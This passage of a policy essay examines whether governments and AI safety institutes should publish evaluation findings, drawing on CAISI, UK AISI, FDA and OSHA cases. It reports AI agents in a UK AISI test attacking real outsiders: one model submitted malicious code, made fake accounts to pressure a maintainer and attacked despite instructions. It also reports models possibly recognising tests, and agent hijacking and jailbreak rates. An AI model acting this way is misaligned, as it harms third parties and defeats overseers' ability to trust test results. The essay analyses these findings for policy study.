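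On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). She accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers, but called the broader measures "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic and failed to give Anthropic the notice that due process requires, and that Hegseth had not followed the established process for such a designation.

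Lin thought the government's stated fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own software was inconsistent with how officials had behaved, since they were still discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive work. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote. In July she had said the record had "gotten worse for the government" after the release of documents including emails between Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and a senior defence official.

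The June order rested on a different concern, that other people would misuse the models, so Lin's ruling on the earlier measures doesn't mean the June order was baseless too. She also ruled for the government on some claims, including those against agencies that had not acted on the ban. But she could judge whether officials believed what they said only because she had their records, and the public could read the emails because Anthropic had sued.

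### An accusation that nobody can appeal

The six Chinese companies that US security agencies accused of distilling American models in September 2026 have had no such opportunity. The agencies' warning included no supporting records in its passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. It also did not ban or fine anyone, so the companies had no order to appeal. When CAISI criticised Chinese models, it at least published scores that the developers could dispute.

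The security agencies could have supported their claim with a few totals, such as how many accounts each company had used and how many requests those accounts had sent. They would find it harder to publish the evidence linking the accounts to the companies, because the companies could use it to hide better next time. But the accusation depends on that link, since someone who opens an account under a false name could be working for DeepSeek, for a reseller or independently. An independent reader with a security clearance could examine the evidence for the link and report how strong it was. The American developers probably have many of the relevant records and could publish their own totals, but they would benefit from action against their Chinese rivals.

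### What an accused company can demand

An American agency that takes formal action against a company usually has to give reasons and keep a record of the material it considered. A court judges the action on those reasons and that record, so the agency can't defend it later with new reasons.

The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi benefited from this rule in 2021. The Defense Department had put it on a list of companies with links to China's military, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. Xiaomi sued, and the department had to produce its reasoning, which relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on an award its founder had received for his services to Chinese socialism. A judge in Washington noted that about 500 business leaders had received the same award, including executives of an infant formula company. He blocked the listing in March, and the department agreed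 to drop it in May.

The US Constitution also gives some companies a right to see evidence. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, investigated the purchase, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects. Ralls could submit its own evidence, but it could not answer the government's concerns because nobody had told it what they were.

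In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. The court held that Ralls should have received notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it, and a chance to rebut that evidence. It did not require the government to show Ralls anything classified, and it did not question the president's judgement that the purchase was a threat.

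Anthropic might have struggled to use either rule against the June order. The 2018 export control law exempts decisions under it from the ordinary statute on reasons and judicial review. Anthropic could still have relied on the Constitution, as Ralls did. The government could have replied that nobody has a right to trade with foreigners, and that in an emergency it may act first and show its evidence later. Those replies would have been less convincing for an order that affected customers and employees inside the United States, especially as the weeks passed. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, before the courts could settle the question.

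The companies in the distillation warning have even weaker claims. Foreign companies with no property or presence in the United States generally can't invoke due process there, and courts rarely review a warning that has no legal effect. Xiaomi could demand a record because the government had penalised it. An agency that only accuses a company can therefore do serious damage without having to produce a record.

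The AI Office works under somewhat stricter rules. In 2013 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the EU had placed on a terrorism sanctions list. It held that judges must check that at least one of the stated reasons for the listing has a solid factual basis. If the authorities cannot show the accused the evidence for security reasons, judges can consider whether a summary would be enough. This protection might not extend to a company that the AI Office criticised in a speech but did not sanction.

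### What the company gets and what the public gets

| Case | What the accused could see | What the public could see | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snap referral | Its own documents, and possibly the complaint | That a complaint existed | No public outcome by September 2025 |
| Surveillance pricing summaries | Each company's own documents | Combined findings and hypothetical examples | No full report by August 2026 |
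| Rite Aid complaint | The complaint and its own records | The complaint, without customers' names | A settlement and a five-year ban |
| June order on Anthropic's models | An order that did not specify the concerns, then talks with officials | Statements from Anthropic and press reports | The government lifted the order after 18 days |
| Supply chain designation of Anthropic | Government records, after it sued | Court filings and a 59-page ruling | The judge ruled mostly for Anthropic |
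| Distillation warning | The published warning | The same warning | The Chinese embassy rejected the claims |

A company needs evidence to defend itself, but once it has won or settled, it has little reason to share what it learned. Anthropic and the Commerce Department presumably discussed the jailbreak in detail before the order ended. Customers who lost access had no right to join those discussions, nor did rival developers who worried that their models would be next. The government could have given Anthropic all its unclassified evidence, as *Ralls* requires, without the public learning anything more. Ralls, the company in that case, settled with the government in 2015, so no court had to decide whether its wind farms were a danger.

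The accused company may prefer secrecy. Snap can't answer an unpublished complaint, but it might still prefer that to a published one. If companies could decide whether the public sees the evidence, they would tend to release it when the case against them is weak and withhold it when the case is strong.

A company may need more detail than the agency publishes to answer an accusation. Readers of the Rite Aid complaint could understand the case without knowing which store's employees had searched the girl, or when, but Rite Aid needed those details to check the story. If some of the evidence came from a rival's confidential files, the agency might have to show it to the company's lawyers under a promise of secrecy and publish only a summary.

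Lawsuits can serve both groups because court records are usually open. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The government had submitted classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not read, but the justices relied only on the public record. The precedent is encouraging because the law was one of the most far-reaching national security measures ever taken against an app. The case was also unusual because Congress had passed a law and set out its concerns publicly, whereas the official who restricted Fable 5 did so in a private letter.

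But the public benefits from a lawsuit only if the company decides to bring one. Anthropic's suit over the supply chain designation gave the public internal emails and a judge's assessment of the government's motives. When the company negotiated over the June order instead, the public got only a post on X, though the evidence may have been just as important. An agency could instead publish a short account when it restricts a product and another when it lifts the restriction, covering the type of harm, how often it occurred in tests, whether similar products had the same problem, and what changed.

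An agency that has only made an allegation should perhaps say less. The FTC had reason to reveal nothing until someone filed the complaint, in fairness to Snap, but it also had reason to describe the danger to keep children safe. It named the company without describing the danger, which was unfair to Snap and of little use to parents.

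## Should AI safety institutes publish their model evaluations?

A regulator like the FTC only occasionally has to decide how much to reveal about an unfinished case, but an institute that tests AI models faces a similar decision after every evaluation. In 2026, White House officials told CAISI, the American institute, to stop publishing its reviews, while UK AISI published detailed findings about dangerous behaviour in American models, including an attempted attack on strangers that began in one of UK AISI's own tests.

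### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Some of the 19 benchmarks were public. CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies and kept them private. NIST summarised the results in a few headline figures.

| What CAISI measured | Headline figure | What the headline leaves open |
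|---|---|---|
| Ability | On software and hacking tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model | Whether that means 20 more tasks in every 100, or a fifth more than DeepSeek's total |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance on 13 benchmarks | Which American model |
| Agent hijacking | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions | How often any of the models did so |
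| Jailbreaks | DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of malicious requests, and American models to 8% | Whether other jailbreaks would narrow the gap |
| Political narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | How often any of the models did so |

In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material, such as an email, that an AI agent reads while working for a user. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

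*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading political narratives at rates of 5% and 12%, compared with 2–3% for American models. The difference is 2 to 10 misleading answers per 100 questions, which might matter more to a newspaper than to an engineer who wants help with code.

News stories also misreported the cost comparison. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the cheaper American model as GPT-5 mini. MeriTalk reversed the comparison, reporting that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more. If a task costs $1 on DeepSeek's best model and 65 cents on GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 mini costs 35% less, but DeepSeek's model costs about 54% more. Readers could correct the mistake because CAISI had published the original figure.

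MeriTalk also pointed out that CAISI had not tested xAI's Grok. The "American models" in the comparison came from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Eric Hartford, who makes AI models, objected more to how officials presented the evidence than to the figures. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he argued that the report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's models. He is right that a model can be easy to trick without being malicious. If a criminal hijacks an agent and steals a user's password, that doesn't mean DeepSeek designed the model to steal it. NIST mostly kept to this distinction in its summary, which describes weaknesses that "may pose a risk", but Commerce Secretary Lutnick blurred it by calling the models "adversary AI". Hartford could make his objection only because CAISI had published enough for him to see what was missing.

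CAISI's later reports included some findings favorable to Chinese developers. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that publicly available hijacking attacks had never worked on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI would have had little reason to publish these results if its only purpose had been to discredit Chinese AI.

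### UK AISI's hardest simulated network

In December 2026 UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares this with the institute's April report that a model had, for the first time, completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way in.

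*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but its medians were 42.6 hours and $429. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

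Twelve successes in a row don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, but its true success rate is probably above 75%. A model that succeeded 75% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of such a run.

The caveats matter more than the sample size. UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Someone who read only that an AI model can break into a hardened network for $168 would overestimate what a criminal could do with the public version. The institute had also tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so the results don't show whether rival models are less dangerous, though it expects to test some of them later.

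A criminal cannot learn how to break into anything from these figures, but the figures give companies a reason to improve their defences. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience.

### UK AISI's report on its own incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers from its systems. AI agents that were supposed to be attacking a simulated network had taken action against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute disclosed this a week later in its *Incident Report*.

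Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The UK AISI traced 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. Together, these figures imply a rate of about one run in five for Mythos 5 and about one in 80 for the other models.

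The institute's 35-page technical report also covered the institute's own decisions. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the report named five possible contributing factors. The institute had disabled some of the models' safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access, and nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

In October the institute published a much longer investigation of the most serious case, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by someone unconnected to the test. Mythos 5 then created fake accounts to press that person to accept the code, but no harm resulted.

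The researchers recreated the situation in a simulation without internet access. They edited the summary that Mythos 5 used to keep track of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 attacked every time, even with all 16. When the researchers asked it directly, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person. After they added an instruction not to attack to the summary, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

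They then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Share of trials with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
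| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models look much safer than Mythos 5 in this table. But they also suspected much more often that they were being tested, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had improved or had learned to recognise tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is similarly hard to interpret, because in 89% of trials it wrote in its reasoning that the simulated results it saw were fabricated.

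UK AISI replaced names and other identifying details with placeholders. A few researchers at the institute and at Anthropic could read the full records of the incident, a larger group could read redacted versions, and METR was to receive access for an independent review. The public got the method, the rates, short excerpts from the models' reasoning, and a list of 15 kinds of bad argument the models used to justify an attack. This is close to what supporters of tiered disclosure recommend. Public bodies rarely publish detailed evidence about their own mistakes, as UK AISI did here.

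### How officials halted CAISI's reports

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST lists far fewer publicly. The public ones include the reports on Chinese models and two joint exercises with UK AISI from late 2024, which covered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. So most of what CAISI knew about American models was unpublished even before the White House intervened.

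Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs the Treasury and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can submit such a model for a voluntary 30-day review before other trusted partners receive it. CNAS, a Washington think tank, published an annotated copy of the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

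Under the order, agencies should share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order neither requires nor forbids publication, and it never mentions CAISI. James Sanders, a researcher at CNAS, called the classified process unusual. Evaluators often keep their questions secret, he wrote, but they routinely publish their methods and results, even for hacking evaluations. He added that secrecy gives officials more leeway over which models to cover, and so requires much greater trust in them. His colleague Daniel Remler thought putting an intelligence agency in charge might discourage allies who were considering American technology.

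A week after the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* that "numerous agencies" were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

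The pause had at least one exception. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI published its assessment in July. Officials may have exempted Chinese models because of the president's AI Action Plan, or they may have approved that report individually. The instruction isn't public, so outsiders can't tell what it covered.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter dated 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. His office released the letter on 30 June in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd supported the administration's efforts to protect critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise, but he asked officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help American researchers and that the DeepSeek report helped businesses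 avoid unsafe products. He read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Neither official appears to have replied publicly.

By November CAISI had still not resumed publishing. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been told to report informally to the White House. The center had no permanent director. One had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and a replacement had resigned after a few months. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. CAISI probably had less protection from political pressure than a year earlier.

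### Would publishing cost an institute its access?

CAISI's halt is weak evidence that developers stop cooperating with an institute that embarrasses them, because officials ordered the halt. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week before the *Journal*'s story, although it may not have wanted CAISI to publish more criticism.

Developers have kept cooperating after some unflattering reports. The American institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and found that public jailbreaks routinely got past the safeguards it tested. Anthropic later renegotiated its agreement with the institute instead of ending it. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed what Mythos 5 had done, and Anthropic then worked closely with UK AISI on the October investigation. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the full reasoning of every model they analysed, including OpenAI's.

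These cases don't prove that publishing has no downsides. Anthropic had an interest in explaining an incident that was already public, and a company that refused to help might have seemed to be hiding something. The Zero Energy report is an even weaker test, because it supported OpenAI's own view that its models had reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability.

An institute is also in a stronger position if several governments want to test the same models. Other governments might become more suspicious of a developer that punished UK AISI for publishing. But if every other institute keeps its findings secret, the one that publishes will look like the difficult partner. CAISI's silence may therefore make it harder for UK AISI to insist on publishing.

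### Who decides what to publish?

The institutes don't appear to have made clear publicly whether a developer can review a draft or delay its release. UK AISI and Anthropic negotiated terms for access to the records of the July incident, discussed their findings with each other, and published separate analyses on the same day, so Anthropic knew at least some of the results in advance. Since UK AISI still published a 60% attack rate for Mythos 5, either Anthropic had no veto or it didn't use one.

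In the United States, officials above CAISI have made recent decisions about publication. White House officials ordered the pause, and Order 14409 makes early access subject to "nondisclosure requirements". The White House is keeping the detailed framework secret and fighting a lawsuit over it, so the public can't see how those requirements work in practice.

If CAISI tests models under cooperative research and development agreements with AI developers, it could have a stronger case for withholding its scores under FOIA than an agency that tested a model independently. Federal laboratories often use these agreements to work with outside partners, and NIST lists one between CAISI and OpenMined, the nonprofit behind the double-blind tests. A federal technology transfer law lets a laboratory withhold some results of such research for up to five years. The law covers results the laboratory produced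 itself, if they would have counted as confidential business information had the partner supplied them.

The institute and the developer should agree on fair terms for publication before testing starts, because afterwards each will know which results it would like to hide. The agreement could, for example, give the developer ten working days to point out factual errors, trade secrets and dangerous details, but leave the final decision to the institute. This would protect unfavourable findings, as would the boundary Dario Amodei has proposed for evaluators inside companies.

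### When readers take a pass for a certificate

Publishing a good result can also mislead people. Before it changed its name, the AI Security Institute wrote that the science was too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe. A developer might still advertise that "the British government found no attacks." That would be literally true of Opus 5.5's result in October, but buyers could take it to mean that the model had been certified as safe.

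Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code in 0% of trials. The 0.3% figure for Mythos 5.1 suggests that the researchers ran about 300 trials per model. If so, a result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, which could mean many attacks if customers used the model for millions of tasks. More importantly, nobody knows how Opus 5.5 would behave if it did not suspect a test.

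An institute can reduce the risk of false reassurance by stating a test's limits next to its result. CAISI did this for GLM-5.2 by specifying that the failed hijacking attacks were "publicly available". A company choosing the model would then know that a determined attacker might invent a better attack. The institute could also use its agreement with a developer to forbid the developer from quoting a result without its limits.

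Secrecy can also create false reassurance. If people know that a government institute tested a model before its release but hear nothing more, many will assume the model passed. A developer can encourage that impression by announcing that it worked with the institute. CAISI's statement that it has completed more than 40 evaluations might reassure people in the same way, although it doesn't include how many models did badly.

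### What a published failure might set off

Publishing a bad result could lower a company's share price, as FDA advisories have done to drug makers. An institute therefore needs to be sure of its facts and give investors enough context to avoid overreacting. If it condemns one model without testing rivals, customers could switch to a product that is just as weak. The institute could also announce publication times in advance so that everyone knows when to expect market-moving news.

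Keeping results secret doesn't remove the financial risk. Officials, the developer's staff and any trusted partners with early access may still know that a model failed, and some of them could trade on the information or pass it to someone who would.

The danger from attackers is more serious. Criminals and foreign spies can use the Zero Energy figures to choose which model to steal or jailbreak and to estimate roughly how much each attack would cost, so officials have reason to worry. Officials can also argue for keeping the threshold for a "covered frontier model" secret, because a developer that knew the threshold might train its model to score just below it.

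But OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at launch, about two weeks before UK AISI published its results, so attackers already knew that the model was good at hacking. The institute's results were more useful to defenders, who could learn how well a hardened network might hold up and how quickly the threat had grown since April. The full records of the break-ins would be far more dangerous to publish, but an institute could use the tools for partial release to withhold them while publishing the success rates.

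The danger that reportedly prompted CAISI's pause was similar to the one UK AISI described in December. Britain, which has close intelligence ties to the United States, thought it could publish results about this kind of danger. Some material in the NSA's classified tests may be less safe to release, because it may reveal weaknesses in real systems or what American spies know about them.

### When the developer's account is the only one

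If an institute publishes nothing, the public has to rely mainly on the developer, whose results can be more favorable than those of independent tests. For example, DeepSeek's own results put its V4 model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's tests, published in May 2026, put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests CAISI ran. On a public software test, V4 scored 74% and Opus 79%. On PortBench, CAISI's private software test, V4 scored 44% and Opus 60%. Contamination could explain the wider gap, but PortBench also tests a different skill, moving programs from one coding language to another, which could explain it too.

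CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, as a precaution against choosing tests that would make DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science test to check that it was running the model properly. It gave V4 an overall rating of 800 and Opus 4.6 a rating of 999. A 200-point gap means three times the odds of solving a task, so Opus would have about a 75% chance of solving a task that V4 had an even chance of solving.

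DeepSeek's developers may have reported their results honestly while preferring tests that suited their model. American developers have the same temptation, but CAISI hasn't published a comparable check on their latest models. Americans can learn much more from its reports about Chinese products that the government wants them to avoid than about the American products most of them use.

The gap has become more important as the US government relies more on companies to police themselves. In September President Trump asked leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, ABC News reported, but his administration hasn't explained how it will monitor them. UK AISI can fill part of the gap, since Americans can read its reports. But it chooses what to test according to British priorities, and it doesn't have to answer questions from Congress. If CAISI found that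 an American developer had overstated a model's safety but didn't publish the finding, the developer's customers might see only the developer's version.

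## What has happened when regulators published

Like AI developers, drug companies leave out bad news when a government body stays silent. For years the FDA kept confidential most of its "complete response letters," in which the agency tells a company why it can't approve a product yet. The company decided how much of that to tell patients and investors.

*Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), by Peter Lurie and other FDA researchers, measures how much the companies left out. It covers 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013. The researchers divided each letter into statements and looked for the same points in the company's press release. Companies issued no press release about 11 of the letters, and another 13 releases included none of the points in the letter. The companies mentioned 93 of the agency's 687 points (14%), and did little better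 on safety and efficacy, mentioning 52 of 341 (15%). Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one company's press release mentioned this.

Two lawyers, Karst and Torrente (2015), objected in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* that the researchers had not recorded which points would matter to investors. A company that left out 20 minor manufacturing queries would look evasive by this measure. They also suspected the FDA of building a case for publishing the letters itself. Their objection about importance is weaker for the most serious omissions. The FDA called for a new clinical trial in 32 of the letters, and in 13 of those cases the company didn't tell the public.

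Companies disclosed even less when the FDA refused to review an application. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, found that companies disclosed only 16 of 103 such refusals, and 35 of the 644 reasons for them. Both studies describe what companies did when the agency didn't publish, so they can't show how much publication would have changed.

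### The FDA begins to publish its letters

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters, with trade secrets removed, and cited Lurie's study as a reason. All of them concerned products it had since approved, and Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that the vast majority were already public. In September the FDA took the more important step of releasing 89 unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promising to publish future letters soon after sending them.

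Researchers could now repeat Lurie's comparison using the announcements companies have made since then. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, told BioSpace that companies seemed to be giving more details, but that she had not yet seen a formal quantitative analysis (*FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*). In February 2026, for example, Disc Medicine published its letter alongside its own announcement of the rejection. Companies have a legal reason to be frank. The law firm Debevoise warned in *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) that investors who sue can quote any mismatch between a company's statement and the letter.

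The drug company Capricor soon complained that the FDA had published its letter to the company without warning and had misinterpreted the company's data. In April 2026 a law firm acting for an unnamed company filed a petition listing confidential details that it said the agency had failed to remove from several letters. According to Fierce Biotech, the FDA then paused publication while proposing a rule to give the policy a firmer legal basis. It posted 14 more letters in July, days after confirming the pause. In October the agency restated its commitment to the policy in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). Six weeks later, Liu (2026) published another report, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

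Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA during President Trump's first term, considered publishing the letters but decided against it. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* reports that he later attributed the decision to the staff time needed to redact them, not to industry's objections. Redaction would be a much greater burden for CAISI, which has a far smaller budget.

Publication may also change the letters. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that the FDA would write its letters differently once it knew the public would read them, and that companies would write their applications differently too. If the agency's reviewers became vaguer, the public would learn less from future letters than from the first batches, which the FDA wrote expecting them to stay private.

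### One press release and 210 inspections

The best evidence that publication changes behaviour comes from workplace safety. In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, adopted a common policy of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever it fined a workplace at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It did not tell employers about the cutoff. A typical release named the workplace and listed the violations and fines. One release, about a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, described missing guardrails and flexible cords used in place of fixed wiring, and the local newspaper ran the story the same day.

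Matthew Johnson, an economist at Duke University, used the cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of inspections and fines. A workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but only the first gets a press release. He therefore compared what happened at workplaces near those fined just above the cutoff with what happened at workplaces near those fined just below it. This method works only if officials did not raise fines above the cutoff to get publicity.

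After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017), a draft of the paper, reports a fall of 1.7 violations per workplace, which implies a drop from about 2.3 to 0.6. The effect weakened with distance but persisted up to 50 kilometres away, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. Serious accidents also became less common, so employers had apparently made workplaces safer rather than just becoming better at passing inspections.

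Johnson (2020) estimated in the final version of *Regulation by Shaming* that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. The draft's estimate was at least 40, although both versions reported the same 73% fall in violations. The conversion into inspections is therefore much less certain than the fall in violations.

Employers improved only where workers could pressure them. Press releases had no effect on compliance in areas with weak unions, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions when unions give them the bargaining power to do so. Local news coverage made the releases more effective, so the closure of local newspapers is a worry for regulators.

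Johnson's results support publishing a finding with a summary of the facts. Little can be inferred from them about publishing the full evidence, because he did not compare detailed releases with vague ones, and OSHA did not send out inspectors' notes or raw measurements. OSHA named workplaces after it had inspected and fined them, whereas the FTC named Snap before any court had seen the complaint, so Johnson's study gives little support for the FTC's decision.

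Publicity can also make behaviour worse. Manwaring and Regan (2024) studied property tax in Uganda and found that telling people about others' tax behaviour made them less likely to comply, because they had overestimated how many others were paying. Simple reminders about enforcement worked better. An AI regulator that announced that most developers skipped a safety test might likewise persuade the careful ones that they were wasting money. OSHA avoided this by reporting a large fine along with each set of violations.

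### Naming the makers of face analysis software

An early test of whether publicity improves AI systems came from researchers rather than a regulator. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that classified people's gender from photographs. Errors were most common for darker-skinned women. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit later that year, adding Amazon and Kairos, and published the comparison in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) cites the first audit as a case in which outside scrutiny led to fairer systems.

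| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit had improved substantially, and Face++ and Microsoft had almost eliminated their errors on this test. But Amazon and Kairos are an imperfect comparison group. Nobody had measured them in the first audit, so they might have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. Face analysis was also advancing quickly in those years, and five companies are too few to separate the effect of publicity from the other differences between them.

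A follow-up audit, *Saving Face* (2020), had less encouraging results. Amazon and Microsoft both released updated software after the public audits, and their smallest gaps between groups were in gender classification, the task that the auditors had publicised. *Saving Face* suggests that companies may fix only the problems on which auditors publish results. If an agency published only that Larch wrote deceptive emails in English, the developer could fix the English emails and leave the chatbot just as helpful to criminals writing in Hindi.

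### How AI developers respond to published findings

In November 2026 the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examined what developers do when outsiders find problems in their most advanced models. It covers 449 evaluations that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Casper and his co-authors extracted 1,120 findings from these evaluations and narrowed them down in stages.

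| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about a named model or developer that may indicate a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Those that met the authors' criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant risks with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 |
| Significant risks without one | 154 |

86% of the significant findings had no adequate response on the public record. A response counted as adequate only if the developer described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access, and said that it was responding to the finding. Governments did not respond much more often. There were signs that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy, but only one case involved binding action.

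The 86% figure may include problems that developers fixed without saying so. A developer that quietly blocked a jailbreak the day after an institute reported it would count as not having responded. If developers had secretly fixed half of the 154 problems, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179, or 57%. The public record would look the same even if they had fixed all of them. Developers have reasons to keep quiet about a fix, since crediting a critic means admitting that the critic was right, and describing the new safeguard might help someone get around it.

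All the findings in the analysis were public, so it can't show whether developers respond more to published findings than to private ones. But it is evidence that publication alone doesn't reliably make developers account for themselves. OSHA could return to a workplace and look for the guardrail, but few outside evaluators can require a developer to let them test a model again. Casper and his co-authors recommend formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, like those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

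Developers also rely mainly on their own tests when they describe their models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. The developers ran 68% of these evaluations themselves.

### Do companies stop cooperating?

Drug regulation offers only indirect evidence, because a company can't sell a new drug without the regulator's permission. In October 2016, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began publishing companies' clinical reports, which describe in detail how they ran their trials and what they found. The agency first removes personal data and confidential business information. It suspended most of this work in 2018, when it was moving from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it in 2023. Companies kept applying for approval throughout, but they would have lost a huge market if they had stopped.

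In 2018 the FDA began a pilot scheme to publish parts of the clinical reports for up to nine new drugs, with the companies' consent. One company took part, and the agency ended the scheme in 2020. CAISI and UK AISI might find it equally hard to recruit developers if they made full publication a condition of testing. But drug companies had little to gain from the FDA's scheme, whereas AI developers get expert testing and a chance to fix dangerous flaws before release.

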